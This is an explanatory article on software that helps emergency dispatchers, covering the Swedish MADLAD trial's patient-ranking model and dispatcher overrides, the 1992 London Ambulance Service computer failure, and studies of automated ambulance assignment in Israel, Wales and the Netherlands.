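In Copenhagen, showing dispatchers an alert made no clear difference to how many cardiac arrests they recognised. MADLAD, a Swedish randomised trial that Spangler and colleagues published in March 2026, tested software that marked the patient it ranked as most at risk when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. The advice changed many decisions, and the sickest patient went first somewhat more often. Dispatchers overrode about one recommendation in five, and on the trial's own measure those overrides did more harm than good. Almost all of the harm came from overriding recommendations that the software had marked as high confidence.

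### Which decisions the trial covered

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland, though the second centre joined only in June 2024. The two regions have about half a million people and, at the busiest times, 32 ambulances. At each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and one dispatcher sends the ambulances. Only adults with priority 2A or 2B, who get an ambulance without sirens, could take part.

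The label "low priority" describes the ambulance response better than the patient's condition. One of the dispatchers whom Hill and colleagues interviewed elsewhere in Sweden called a 2A "a priority 1 without blue lights". *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) partly supports this with Uppsala figures for 2016 to 2018, which cover patients whom ambulances took to an emergency department. Hospitals admitted 52% of the 2A patients, the same share as at priority 1B, and 3.7% of the 2A patients died in hospital, compared with 4.0% at 1B. The nurses had still detected a difference in urgency, since crews drove 25% of the 1B patients to hospital with sirens on, compared with only 4% of the 2A patients.

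Dispatchers decided which situations entered the trial. They were told to leave out any where the calls came more than 30 minutes apart or the choice depended on where the patients were. They also left out those where conditions at the scene mattered, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or one already with health care staff. These are some of the best reasons to depart from a medical ranking, and the dispatchers in Hill's interviews treated distance and cover as part of every decision. Excluding these cases let the trial isolate medical judgement, but it also means the results can't be applied directly to an ordinary queue, where a dispatcher may pass over the top-ranked patient because the free ambulance is an hour away.

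After the dispatcher selected the patients and pressed the button, the server randomly showed or withheld the ranking. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses before choosing. According to the trial's registration, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, staff were "encouraged but not required to comply" with the ranking, so the compliance rate reflects some institutional backing for the tool.

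### How the model ranks patients

The ranking comes from openTriage, an open-source program the researchers developed in Uppsala. According to *EMDAI*, a project page from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, the agency contributed about 3.1 million kronor between 2017 and 2020. The page also describes how poor data from the centre's existing decision support delayed the work until an update in May 2019, and how studies of the way staff worked led the developers to redesign the tool.

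The first version predicted hospital admission, critical care and death within two days, and gave the three equal weight. Spangler and colleagues tested it on patients from 2018 using the concordance index, the probability that a model ranks a patient who had an outcome above one who did not; guessing would score 0.5. Using only information available to the dispatch centre, the model scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on the three outcomes, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for the priorities nurses assigned. The comparison is a little unfair to the nurses, who had only four priority levels to choose from and weren't trying to predict who would be admitted.

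The version in the trial uses 2,367 pieces of information about each call. Of these, 861 represent particular answers to questions in the nurses' decision support, and 1,432 represent words and two-word phrases that had appeared more than 500 times in the nurses' free-text notes. The remaining 74 cover the type of call, the patient's age and sex, the location and the time. The program checks which of the listed words and phrases appear in a note, but does not interpret whole sentences. If a nurse writes "no chest pain", it registers "no chest" and "chest pain", if both are common enough to be on its list.

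From this information the program builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. This method, gradient boosting, copes well with missing answers, and most answers are missing for any given patient because a nurse asks only the questions that fit the complaint. The program estimates the probability of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Weight |
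|---|---|
| The crew's first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness finds something abnormal | 4 |
| The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as medicine or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| The patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

The weights matter when patients are sick in different ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted average of the four probabilities. A breathless man with probabilities of 40%, 10%, 60% and 50% scores 36%. A woman with abdominal pain and probabilities of 20%, 10%, 80% and 70% scores 31%. He goes first, although she is more likely to need treatment and a hospital bed. Spangler and colleagues chose the weights so that the score would behave like NEWS2, which sums points for abnormal vital signs. This choice affects how far their main result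 can be trusted.

### What the nurses contribute

The model works from what the nurses record, so difficulties in their calls also affect the model. *Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres* (Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues, 2025) covers three centres in central Sweden that use the same rule-based decision support. Two of the MADLAD researchers took part in the study. The decision support first rules out immediate threats to life and then covers the symptoms, but it has no script, so nurses can steer the conversation. Of 27,805 calls, the researchers classed 17.6% as potentially difficult, most often because the symptoms were vague.

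In one recorded call, a woman with limited Swedish asks for an ambulance for her neighbour, who has been "very ill". She says the neighbour breathes only once every 20 minutes, which can't be true, and has not urinated for three days. The nurse tries to find out whether the neighbour has a fever, what a doctor said the day before and whether the caller is with the patient. After seven minutes, the nurse sends an ambulance without sirens. The neighbour would then join the kind of queue that the trial studied, and the model would have to rank her using whatever the nurse had managed to write down.

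In earlier interviews, some nurses at these centres said that for a cardiac arrest they turned to the decision support and followed the steps. For rarer events, such as an electric shock, it might have no matching entry, and they then had to manage on their own. Nurses also described patients whose problem they could not identify from the program or their own experience, although they could tell that something was wrong. Such an impression is a plausible reason to override a ranking, since the model can use it only if the nurse puts it into words.

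For *Stay Calm and Pick Up Signs to Understand the Cause*, Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues (2026) listened to 123 of the difficult calls. In 76% of them, the nurse probed for signs of the underlying cause, for example by asking the caller to hold the phone to the patient's mouth so that the nurse could hear the breathing. Holmström and colleagues note that nurses may overrule the decision support when a call is too urgent or stressful to complete every question, and that this is reasonable in some situations but may endanger patients in others.

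Researchers followed up 1,089 patients to whom Swedish dispatch nurses had not sent an ambulance and found six avoidable harms. All six patients would have got an ambulance if the nurses had strictly followed the decision support. But a search for harm finds only the overrides that went wrong, and many others may have spared an ambulance without hurting anyone. The MADLAD trial is a better test because it counts both good and bad overrides.

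### Whether the sickest patient went first

Spangler and colleagues analysed 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2, calculated from the first vital signs the crew measured.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Patient with the highest NEWS2 went first | 62.5% | 68.3% |
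| Patient with the worst combined outcomes went first (first centre only) | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| Average lead in NEWS2 of the patient who went first | 0.62 points | 1.08 points |
| Median total wait before dispatch, patient who went first | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch, patient who went first | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The odds ratio for the main result is 1.28, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.63. The best estimate is an improvement of 5.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations, but the interval ranges from no improvement to a gain of almost 11 points.

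Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. This is above half, even though some situations involved three or more patients, because the researchers counted any choice between equally sick patients as correct. These ties raise both groups' scores and make the difference between them look smaller, since advice can't help when every choice counts as correct. Dispatchers without advice scored 6.8 points above chance, and those with advice scored 12.6 points above it. The software therefore nearly doubled their advantage over random choice, which reflects the difficulty of judging these patients by telephone as much as the quality of the software.

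Many of the wrong choices must also have been minor. The average NEWS2 was about 3, and sending an ambulance to a patient with 2 points before one with 3 is a small mistake. The average lead, which takes the size of the gap into account, grew from 0.62 to 1.08 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.086).

With advice, dispatchers took about half as long to go from the comparison to a decision, or 106 seconds less. Spangler and colleagues had not planned to analyse these times. The marker probably gave the conversation with the nurses a starting point, or settled it. The difference matters little to a patient who has already waited half an hour, but it frees time for a dispatcher who is working alone. The trial can't show whether the shorter conversations were more efficient or merely less thorough.

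Some of the advice must have made decisions worse. The ranking moved about 27 of every 100 choices to the model's top-ranked patient, for a net gain of only 5.8. If the two patients in each of those 27 choices had differed in how sick they were, about 16 choices would have changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. Ties would lower both numbers. Even with ties, a fair number of patients lost a place they would have had without the software, and the trial showed a net gain only because more patients gained one.

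Baseline agreement was 54.0%, only slightly above the 47% or so expected from random choice with an average of 2.2 patients per situation. Dispatchers and the model were both better than chance at finding the patient with the highest NEWS2, but since they agreed so little, they must have relied on largely different things. The model was more likely than dispatchers to give first place to patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and general complaints of old age.

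### What the overrides cost

The dispatchers did not outperform the model, even though they could combine its recommendations with different information of their own. They followed the model in 80.9% of situations and sent the sickest patient an ambulance first in 68.3%. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have raised the latter figure to 72.2% (odds ratio 1.56 against the group without advice, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.00).

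The gap of 3.9 percentage points must come entirely from the overrides, because the outcome is the same in every situation where the dispatcher did what the model recommended. Overrides made up 19.1% of situations, so within them the model's accuracy exceeded the dispatchers' by

3.9 / 19.1 ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percentage points. In numbers, dispatchers overrode the model in about 126 of 660 situations and ended up with about 26 fewer correct choices than if they had followed it.

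Many of the overrides could still have been right. If all 126 had been choices between two patients who weren't equally sick, the model would have been right in 76 and the dispatcher in 50. In the joint-accuracy formula, dispatchers would then have corrected about 27% of the model's errors and spoiled about 16% of its right answers, which is more than the roughly 10% at which the two effects would have balanced. A dispatcher could easily remember several overrides that had clearly been right and not suspect that the overall effect was negative.

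The estimate comes from few cases, and a rough 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 3 to almost 40 points. Overriding therefore probably reduced accuracy, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. The researchers also decided on this analysis only after the trial.

Overrides were not the main source of error either. Under the same simplifying assumption, dispatchers who received advice made about 209 wrong choices, and in roughly 130 of these they had followed a wrong recommendation. In many of those cases, they might have chosen the same patient without the advice. If they had always followed the recommendations, they would still have chosen wrongly in more than a quarter of situations.

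### Red marks and orange marks

The researchers had used pilot data to set the boundary between red (high confidence) and orange (low confidence) so that about half of the cases would fall on each side. Had dispatchers always followed the model, the sickest patient would have gone first in 78.5% of the red situations and 67.4% of the orange ones, so the colours did indicate how reliable a recommendation was. But dispatchers followed red and orange recommendations almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

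Spangler and colleagues also simulated a mixture that used the model's choices in red situations and the dispatchers' actual choices in orange ones. It reached 71.8%, almost as good as full compliance. Together with the other published percentages, this suggests that the overrides did most of their harm in red situations.

| | Red | Orange | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, approximately | 285 | 375 | 660 |
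| Dispatcher followed the model | 81.7% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Sickest first if always followed | 78.5% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Sickest first in practice | about 70% | about 67% | 68.3% |
| Overrides | about 52 | about 74 | about 126 |
| Net correct choices lost | about 23 | about 3 | about 26 |

Overriding an orange recommendation did almost no harm, because the dispatchers were right about as often as the model was, but overriding a red one was usually a mistake. The numbers are small and the overrides were judged in hindsight, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

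It also complicates the researchers' conclusion that the loss came from dispatchers not following the tool closely enough. They link this to what Blomberg and colleagues had reported from Copenhagen, and call for work on how to build trust in such systems. More trust in red recommendations would have helped, but more trust in orange ones would have gained almost nothing and might have discouraged dispatchers from discussing the cases in which their opinion was as good as the software's.

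Nobody has tested why the colours made so little difference. Dispatchers may have taken red to mean a sicker patient rather than a more certain prediction, since red often stands for urgency in emergency work. Their conversations with the nurses may also have mattered more than the colours. A nurse who is worried about a patient she has just spoken to will presumably argue for that patient whatever colour marker another patient has.

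Dispatchers could hardly have learned from experience that the two colours differed in accuracy. A person would need to see about 250 recommendations of each colour, and learn how every patient turned out, to tell an accuracy of 78.5% from one of 67.4% with reasonable certainty. The group with advice comprised 660 situations, spread over nearly four years and all the dispatchers at two centres. Dispatchers also cleared each marker after sending the ambulance, before any crew had examined the patient. A centre that wants its staff to treat the two colours differently will probably have to tell them how often each is right.

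### Compliance over time

Spangler and colleagues found no evidence that staff became more or less likely to follow the tool over time. They had wondered whether staff would follow it more as it became routine or less as they lost faith in it. The estimated odds of following a recommendation changed by a factor of 0.98 per month (95% interval 0.97 to 1.001, P = 0.07).

A decline of 2% a month in the odds of compliance, compounded over the trial's 46 months, would cut those odds by about 60%. Around an average of 80.9%, compliance would fall from about 87% at the start to 73% at the end. The decline may be due to chance, as the interval just includes no change, and a second centre that joined near the end could have affected it. But the data fit a substantial loss of compliance at least as well as they fit stability, so a service that adopted the tool would need to keep checking compliance.

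The model's performance was more stable, though the researchers retrained it in December 2021, after a committee monitoring the trial saw signs that its predictions were getting worse, and again when the second centre joined. The model's correlation with NEWS2 did not decline after these updates.

When dispatchers had no advice, their odds of making a correct choice stayed flat over the years. The researchers had thought that staff might learn from the recommendations they saw and apply the lessons when the software gave none, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. The lack of improvement suggests that the benefit would disappear if the software were switched off.

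### How firm the results are

Using NEWS2 as the standard probably favours the model. Spangler and colleagues argue that it is fair to both sides because the model was not trained on NEWS2, but they set the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the model's score resemble it. NEWS2 also ignores pain, so a dispatcher who overrides the model to send an ambulance sooner to a woman with a broken hip and normal vital signs will have made an error by this measure. The secondary outcome, which includes treatment and hospital admission, gave a similar result, but the model was built to predict those outcomes. Some of the 20-point deficit may therefore reflect dispatchers' different view of need rather than worse judgement.

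The model favored patients with fever or trouble breathing, possibly because these complaints tend to produce abnormal vital signs and so score high on NEWS2. But dispatchers may also have been underestimating how serious these complaints were, in which case the model's advice corrected a real mistake.

The main result is only just statistically significant, with a P value of 0.047. Crews had not recorded every vital sign, and 4% to 5% of the values were still missing after the researchers added hospital measurements. The researchers filled these gaps with ten sets of plausible values drawn partly at random. They report that changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, can change whether the result is significant, and they sensibly ask readers not to treat the P value as conclusive.

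The trial's planned sample was also too small. The researchers planned for 1,500 situations, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting an expected rise in correct choices from 65.3% to 70.3% with advice. By the standard formula, an 80% chance would require nearly 1,400 situations in each group, and 1,500 in total would give only slightly better than even odds. They stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping early can bias a trial if the researchers have seen the results, but this is a minor concern here because they had written the main analysis before extracting the outcomes.

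The unequal size of the groups is harder to dismiss. Before exclusions, 969 situations had been assigned to advice and 876 to no advice, and an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers who got no advice tried again. To prevent this, they had programmed the server to keep the same patients in the same group, but a dispatcher could avoid this rule by adding another patient. Of the 350 comparisons they excluded because nobody sent an ambulance before the next attempt, 200 had begun without advice.

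If dispatchers tried again mainly when they were unsure, these exclusions would have removed difficult cases from the group without advice and made unaided judgement look better than it was. The true benefit would then be larger than 5.8 points. Other patterns remain possible, even though the patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex. The repeated attempts do suggest that some dispatchers wanted the recommendation.

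The researchers excluded a further 250 situations because at least one patient in each declined to take part after receiving a letter about the study. These patients resembled the others, so excluding them mainly reduced the sample size.

The trial did not test whether the tool improved survival. Deaths within 30 days counted only as part of one component of the secondary outcome, which measured whether the right patient had gone first. Going first may have helped that patient little, and the others still got an ambulance later. Spangler and colleagues limited the trial to low-priority patients to reduce the risk of harm, and they now think that similar tools "may be safely pursued" for patients at higher risk. Their monitoring committee had identified no safety incidents. But in the earlier follow-up of patients who had been refused an ambulance, none of the six avoidable harms had appeared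 in the existing incident reports, so the lack of identified incidents is weak support for using such tools with sicker patients.

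## Choosing which ambulance to send: London in 1992 and Israel today

The Swedish ranking trial excluded situations in which the choice depended on where the patients were. Location is the starting point for choosing an ambulance, and software should handle it well because distances are easier to calculate than a patient's condition is to judge by telephone. The best-documented attempt to automate the choice, in London in 1992, collapsed within two days because the software had the wrong information about its ambulances and staff could no longer correct it. A 2026 study describes Israeli dispatchers who can still choose for themselves and who use automatic assignment less as events become more complex.

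### How software picks a vehicle

The software recommends an ambulance based on where each one is, whether it is free, and how long it would take to reach the patient. A tracking device in the vehicle reports its position. The crew reports its status by pressing buttons on a terminal, for example when they arrive at the patient or leave the hospital. The program removes the busy vehicles, estimates a travel time for each of the others and recommends the quickest. If a crew forgets to press the button after leaving a hospital, the program leaves their ambulance out, even if it is the closest to the patient.

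Some services give dispatchers information but no recommendation. In Canberra, according to the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*, a live map shows the dispatcher where every crew is and how long it has been on a job or at a hospital. A dispatcher there calls the map a powerful tool but says "it doesn't make the decision for you".

*Why the closest ambulance cannot be dispatched* examined a city fire department whose software lost track of ambulances once they left their stations. Dispatchers had to guess which one was closer, and nobody could find out how often they guessed correctly. Without position records, a service can't tell whether an override was a good decision.

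### Why the nearest ambulance can be the wrong one

The most common rule is to send the closest free ambulance, at least to life-threatening emergencies. Reuter-Oppermann, Morana and Hottum, in *Towards Designing an Assistant for Semi-Automatic EMS Dispatching*, illustrate its weakness with two consecutive emergencies. The figures used here for their example are invented. Ambulances should arrive within 15 minutes, and the first patient is not in danger.

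| Ambulance sent to the first patient | First patient waits | Second patient waits |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| One further away | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sending the nearest ambulance makes the second patient wait too long. Sending the other one gets help to both in time, but the dispatcher has to decide before knowing whether there will be a second call. If the probability of a second call is *q*, the expected total wait is 5 + 25*q* minutes with the nearest ambulance and 12 + 8*q* minutes with the other. These are equal when *q* = 7/17, or about 41%. Below that, holding back the nearest ambulance makes patients wait longer on average. But it still reduces the expected number of late arrivals, however unlikely the second call is, because 12 minutes is on time.

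So whether an override to preserve cover was correct can depend on the service's target. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei simulated a Dutch region and found that their alternative to the closest-vehicle rule reduced the fraction of late arrivals by 13%. Reuter-Oppermann and colleagues, describing a rule by the same group, note that the average response time went up. A service with a legal time limit might accept that trade, but the first patient in the example waits seven minutes longer for the benefit of someone who may never call. That delay would be indefensible for a cardiac arrest, and Reuter-Oppermann and colleagues keep the closest-vehicle rule for life-threatening cases.

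Better prediction could in principle do far more. *An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* cites another result from Jagtenberg's group, in which the closest-vehicle rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the best possible plan made with every call known in advance, so that plan would have avoided 63% of them. Neither dispatchers nor software can know the next call, so most of that gap will remain, but it shows how much the consequences of an assignment depend on later calls.

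The nearest crew may also lack the right skills, or be at the end of a long shift. Wong, Hayes and Moore found that dispatchers with several vehicles to choose from normally send the crew that best fits the case, while trying to share the work fairly. For a later paper, *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?*, they surveyed 24 dispatchers at two centres in New Zealand. The dispatchers rated 38 factors by how much each complicated the job and how often it occurred, and the researchers added the two ratings to give a score out of 10.

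In Auckland, keeping the region covered scored 7.69, while in the rural south it scored near the bottom of the scale. Southern towns are about an hour's drive apart, which may leave dispatchers with little to decide. Auckland's map-based software couldn't track ambulances in transit, and locating them scored 8 in Auckland, second only to high workload. Wong and colleagues also note that dispatchers often have a next job in mind for an ambulance but don't enter it until the ambulance is sent, because plans change so quickly. A program that treats such an ambulance as free may recommend it for another job, which the dispatcher will have a good reason to refuse.

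### What Dutch dispatchers' choices can teach a program

One way to capture such reasons is to learn them from past decisions. In *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation*, Theeuwes, van Houtum and Zhang (2021) trained a decision tree on dispatch records from Brabant-Zuidoost, a region in the south of the Netherlands, to reproduce the dispatchers' choices of ambulance. They then used what the tree had learned to refine the closest-vehicle rule, which gave them a model of current practice that they could run in a simulation.

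They then added two policies, redispatching and re-evaluation. In ambulance planning, redispatching usually means diverting an ambulance from a less urgent patient to a more urgent one, and re-evaluation means reconsidering an assignment when a better vehicle becomes free. Together, the policies raised the share of highly urgent calls that an ambulance reached on time by 0.77 percentage points, or about one call in 130. The region would otherwise have needed seven more ambulance shifts a week to achieve the same gain. The gain may also be similar to Jagtenberg's, since a 13% reduction in late arrivals is 0.78 points if 6% of ambulances are late.

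The 0.77 points measure the benefit of adding the policies to what dispatchers already did, not whether the dispatchers' own departures from the closest-vehicle rule helped. The researchers evidently found that dispatchers departed from the rule too often for it to describe practice well. But a decision tree trained on past choices reproduces bad decisions along with good ones, and only a simulation comparing that model with the unmodified rule could show whether the departures helped overall.

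The simulation also follows the new policies whenever they apply. In a real control room, redispatching would mean telling a crew to turn round while their patient is still waiting, and a dispatcher who had just promised that patient an ambulance might well refuse. If dispatchers accepted only half of these recommendations, the service would probably get much less than the full benefit.

### What London automated

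London's control room worked on paper until 1992. A call taker wrote the details on a form, which travelled by conveyor belt to a colleague who sorted the forms by area. An allocator then chose an ambulance, using notes on each vehicle's location and status, and another member of staff alerted the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all this. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how managers decided to replace the paper system with almost complete automation in one step, which no other British emergency service had attempted.

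Under the new design, the software proposed the nearest free ambulance, and the call taker could accept the proposal and send the vehicle if it was within 11 minutes of the patient. Human allocators were to handle only calls with no ambulance that close. The limit was presumably the 14-minute response standard minus three minutes for dispatch. An operator formally consented to each of the software's proposals, but that operator was a call taker who had no particular reason to know what the rest of the fleet was doing.

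The rule also made no provision for wrong data, when human judgement was needed just as much as when ambulances were far away. The software calculated the 11 minutes from the same position and status data that it used to choose the vehicle. If it wrongly placed an ambulance close to the patient, the call met the condition and bypassed the allocator.

The data were often wrong, as managers could have learned from nine months of partial operation. Crews' status reports sometimes went missing because radio channels were overloaded or crews hadn't pressed the buttons. Tracking failed in radio blackspots. An error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle until October, and the software sometimes failed to propose the nearest ambulance even when it had the right information. During those months, allocators worked beside radio operators, kept paper records and overrode the software's suggestions when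 necessary. The service was still far from good, but staff were in a position to catch most errors.

Crews also overrode the software. Ambulance stations had traditionally chosen which of their vehicles to send, and some still sent a different one from the one assigned. Even a sensible substitution meant that the software marked the wrong vehicle as busy, and it might then recommend the one that had already left for another patient's call. Managers expected the computer to end this practice, an expectation the inquiry called "misguided or naive".

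### 26 October 1992

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service switched to the full system. Managers had rearranged the control room, removed the paper records and merged three separately run areas into one. They had also separated the allocators from the radio operators and from the staff who dealt with exception messages, which were notices of problems such as a crew taking the wrong vehicle. From then on, staff were to use only the vehicles the software proposed.

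Few calls came in at first, and staff coped. As the morning got busier, wrong information accumulated faster than they could correct it. If an ambulance had delivered its patient but its "free" message was lost, the software still listed it as busy, so the next patient nearby got an ambulance from further away. That ambulance spent longer on the road, leaving fewer for everyone else. The finished call could also reappear on the list of calls needing attention, because the software had not registered the normal sequence of status reports, and an exception message might appear as well.

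Exception messages that nobody had dealt with generated more exception messages. The software did not sort them by importance, and as the lists grew, older entries scrolled off the top of the screen. The longer lists also slowed the computers down, as did the search for more and more distant ambulances. At one point somebody cleared the exception queue to speed things up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People who had been waiting rang again, which gave the call takers more calls to answer, and the software often failed to recognise the duplicates.

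Even checking a recommendation could make matters worse. When an allocator selected a vehicle on the screen, the software prevented anyone else from assigning it while the allocator tried to contact the crew. Managers had also told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum. As a result, more of the computer's messages reached the ambulances, but some sent two crews to the same patient, and staff no longer corrected such mistakes by voice.

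The joint-accuracy formula treats the software's accuracy, *p*, and the share of its errors that operators correct, *a*, as separate quantities, but in London both fell together. Staff who can correct 20 errors an hour will catch all of them when there are 20, but only a third when there are 60. In London, the uncorrected errors also led to further errors. An operator's record of catching mistakes on an ordinary day may therefore be a poor guide to how many they will catch when the software makes far more.

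On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to printing out the calls and letting people choose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the computers locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in a piece of code that used a little memory each time an ambulance was sent and never freed that memory. The backup computer didn't take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they hadn't lost a call, then returned to pen and paper.

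This second failure was the only one in which the computer technically broke down, and it did much less harm. The early hour was the main reason, but it must also have helped that everyone could see the system had stopped. On 26 October the system had kept producing recommendations, and staff had to discover one at a time which were wrong.

### The delays and the alleged deaths

The inquiry established that patients waited longer. On 26 October, the average wait for an answer to an emergency call peaked at about ten minutes. On both days, the share of ambulances that arrived within 15 minutes was well below the October average. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described calls that disappeared and ambulances that took several hours to arrive.

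But London's ambulances had been slow before this. In the House of Commons on 28 October, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, said that only 64% of responses in London came within 14 minutes, compared with a standard of 95% and the 97.4% achieved in Greater Manchester (Hansard, 1992). She also blamed a dramatic increase in calls. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported 600 more calls than the usual 2,300 or so.

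The inquiry rejected that explanation. Ambulances carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day in October, and excluding repeat calls, demand was only 6% above average. Most of the apparent surge came from people calling back to ask where their ambulance was. Managers had also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one of many causes.

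Reports of deaths began at once. One MP told the Commons about a woman who had waited 45 minutes after a heart attack and died after her husband drove her to hospital. The press reported up to 20 deaths, and a union said that the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry replied that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for any death. It asked newspapers and broadcasters to make this clear.

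That reply doesn't settle the matter. The 26 cases cover a period that began almost a year before the breakdown, whereas The Independent wrote that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since October 1992. Either nearly all the cases came after the breakdown or one of the dates is wrong. It is also very hard to prove that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had come 30 minutes sooner, and a delay can reduce many people's chances of survival without being the proven cause of any one death. There were long delays, and they probably caused some deaths, though this has not been established. Middlesex University's catalogue of software failures nevertheless lists the effect as "Loss of life".

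Some of the cases raised in Parliament were unrelated to those two days. In July, an 18-year-old had died of an asthma attack after an ambulance set off promptly but couldn't find the address. Her MP blamed a shortage of local ambulances, which meant the crew didn't know the area. Full automation would have made this kind of problem more common, because the software sent the nearest free vehicle regardless of where it was based. Crews complained that they were working further and further from home. Software that estimates travel times as if every crew knew the streets equally well will sometimes send the wrong crew.

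The inquiry said the principles of using software to help choose ambulances were sound and recommended introducing them over several years. People would first choose vehicles using reliable information, and later the software would make suggestions to specialist allocators. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only once everyone had complete confidence in the suggestions. The inquiry thought the consequences of sending the wrong ambulance were likely to outweigh the time saved by combining call taking and allocation.

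### Dispatchers who switch to manual

London's managers decided in advance which calls needed a human allocator, whereas the dispatchers in *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Israel, decided for themselves. The study found that they used an automatic system for assigning ambulances less when events were more complex. Services buy such systems largely to help with complicated situations, so the dispatchers were setting the tool aside where it was supposed to be most useful. The study's abstract doesn't give the size of the decrease.

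AFMDA's *AI is changing the way Israel's EMS and fire services respond* (2023) describes such software at Magen David Adom, the country's main emergency medical service. The software shows dispatchers the ambulances, motorcycles and defibrillators in an area and can move crews there before anyone calls. If someone has been shot, it also alerts the police automatically. AFMDA is a charity that raises money for the service, and the praise in the source comes from the head of the division that built the software.

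An event may be "complex" because there are many patients, because the caller doesn't know the address, or because three other emergencies are going on at once. A program that chooses one vehicle at a time may be of little use at a motorway pile-up, but it could have a large advantage when several separate patients are waiting. Dispatchers with ten free ambulances can assign three of them to three patients in 720 ways, and software can compare them all in an instant. The dispatchers whom Wong and colleagues studied typically started with the stations closest to the incident and worked outwards, a sensible shortcut that could easily miss a better combination.

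The kinder interpretation is that Israeli dispatchers switch to manual because they have information the software lacks. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed a specialist team in Wales that watches nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends critical care crews to about 15 of them. A clinician and an experienced allocator work side by side and communicate mostly with each other, often by giving updates the other hasn't asked for. If staff share the important details of difficult events this way, software that uses only the computer record will recommend the wrong vehicle more often as events become more difficult.

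Wilson and colleagues don't think this rules out help from software, and they found the first of the team's three decision steps to be the most promising place for it. In a dispatch room like this one, a program might be more useful for drawing attention to the right call than for making the final choice.

The less flattering interpretation is that dispatchers reject good advice when they most need it. Difficult events make people want to take control, whether or not they will do better. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that people relied on a decision aid according to how accurate they thought it was, which was not necessarily how accurate it was. They also tended to take longer to decide when they used the aid. A dispatcher who expects the software to fail in a complex event and slow the decision will avoid using it there, and so never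 find out whether they were right.

The pattern of use can't show which interpretation is correct, because dispatchers could behave the same way whether switching to manual helps or hurts. Suppose the software chooses well in 95% of simple events and 70% of complex ones. If dispatchers on their own choose well in 75% of complex events, they are right to switch to manual. If they choose well in only 60%, switching makes things worse, even though the software is less reliable in complex events than in simple ones.

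*Between Compliance and Complexity* concludes that transparent software and users' trust are critical to successful automation. Falling use in complex events is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true. Dispatchers might trust the software completely for simple events and use it less in complex ones because they know it wasn't designed for them. If so, persuading them to trust it more would do harm.

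Comparing response times for automatic and manual assignments wouldn't settle the question either. The manual ones would probably look slower because dispatchers had kept the difficult events for themselves, much as Swedish dispatchers passed their hard calls to nurses. It would be better to run the software in the background during every event and record which vehicle it would have sent. That vehicle's travel time is fairly easy to estimate from its recorded position, unlike the diagnosis of a patient nobody examined. Researchers could then see whether dispatchers' choices in complex events were faster than the software's, and ask experienced colleagues to judge the slower ones, since some would have preserved cover or sent a better-qualified crew.

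### Whether automation gets ambulances there sooner

Automatic dispatch shortens the time it takes to choose an ambulance, by roughly 20 to 30 seconds on the most urgent calls in Sweden. Fredman and Byrsell also write that the time between the emergency call and the ambulance's arrival has fallen significantly, especially for cardiac arrests, but they give no figures. The 106 seconds saved in the Swedish ranking trial came from choosing between patients, so that result isn't evidence about choosing between ambulances.

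Saving a few seconds on every call can be worthwhile if the software doesn't choose the wrong vehicle much more often than a dispatcher would. If automation saves 25 seconds per call and a wrong choice adds a five-minute delay, the average wait falls as long as the software makes fewer than one additional wrong choice in 12 calls. London's planners hoped for a larger saving, from a three-minute standard to less than a minute in simple cases. With that saving, the average wait would have fallen even if each wrong choice added ten minutes, as long as the software made fewer than about one additional error in five calls. On 26 October the errors also delayed later calls, so this kind of calculation would have been far too optimistic.

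Mistakes matter less when the responder is a volunteer, because a volunteer who runs to the wrong place loses a few minutes but no ambulance leaves its area uncovered. This is a good reason to automate volunteer alerts first. In 2024, SOS Alarm tested automatic alerts in three Swedish regions, sending them to volunteers trained in resuscitation, and Fredman and Byrsell call the result a clear success.

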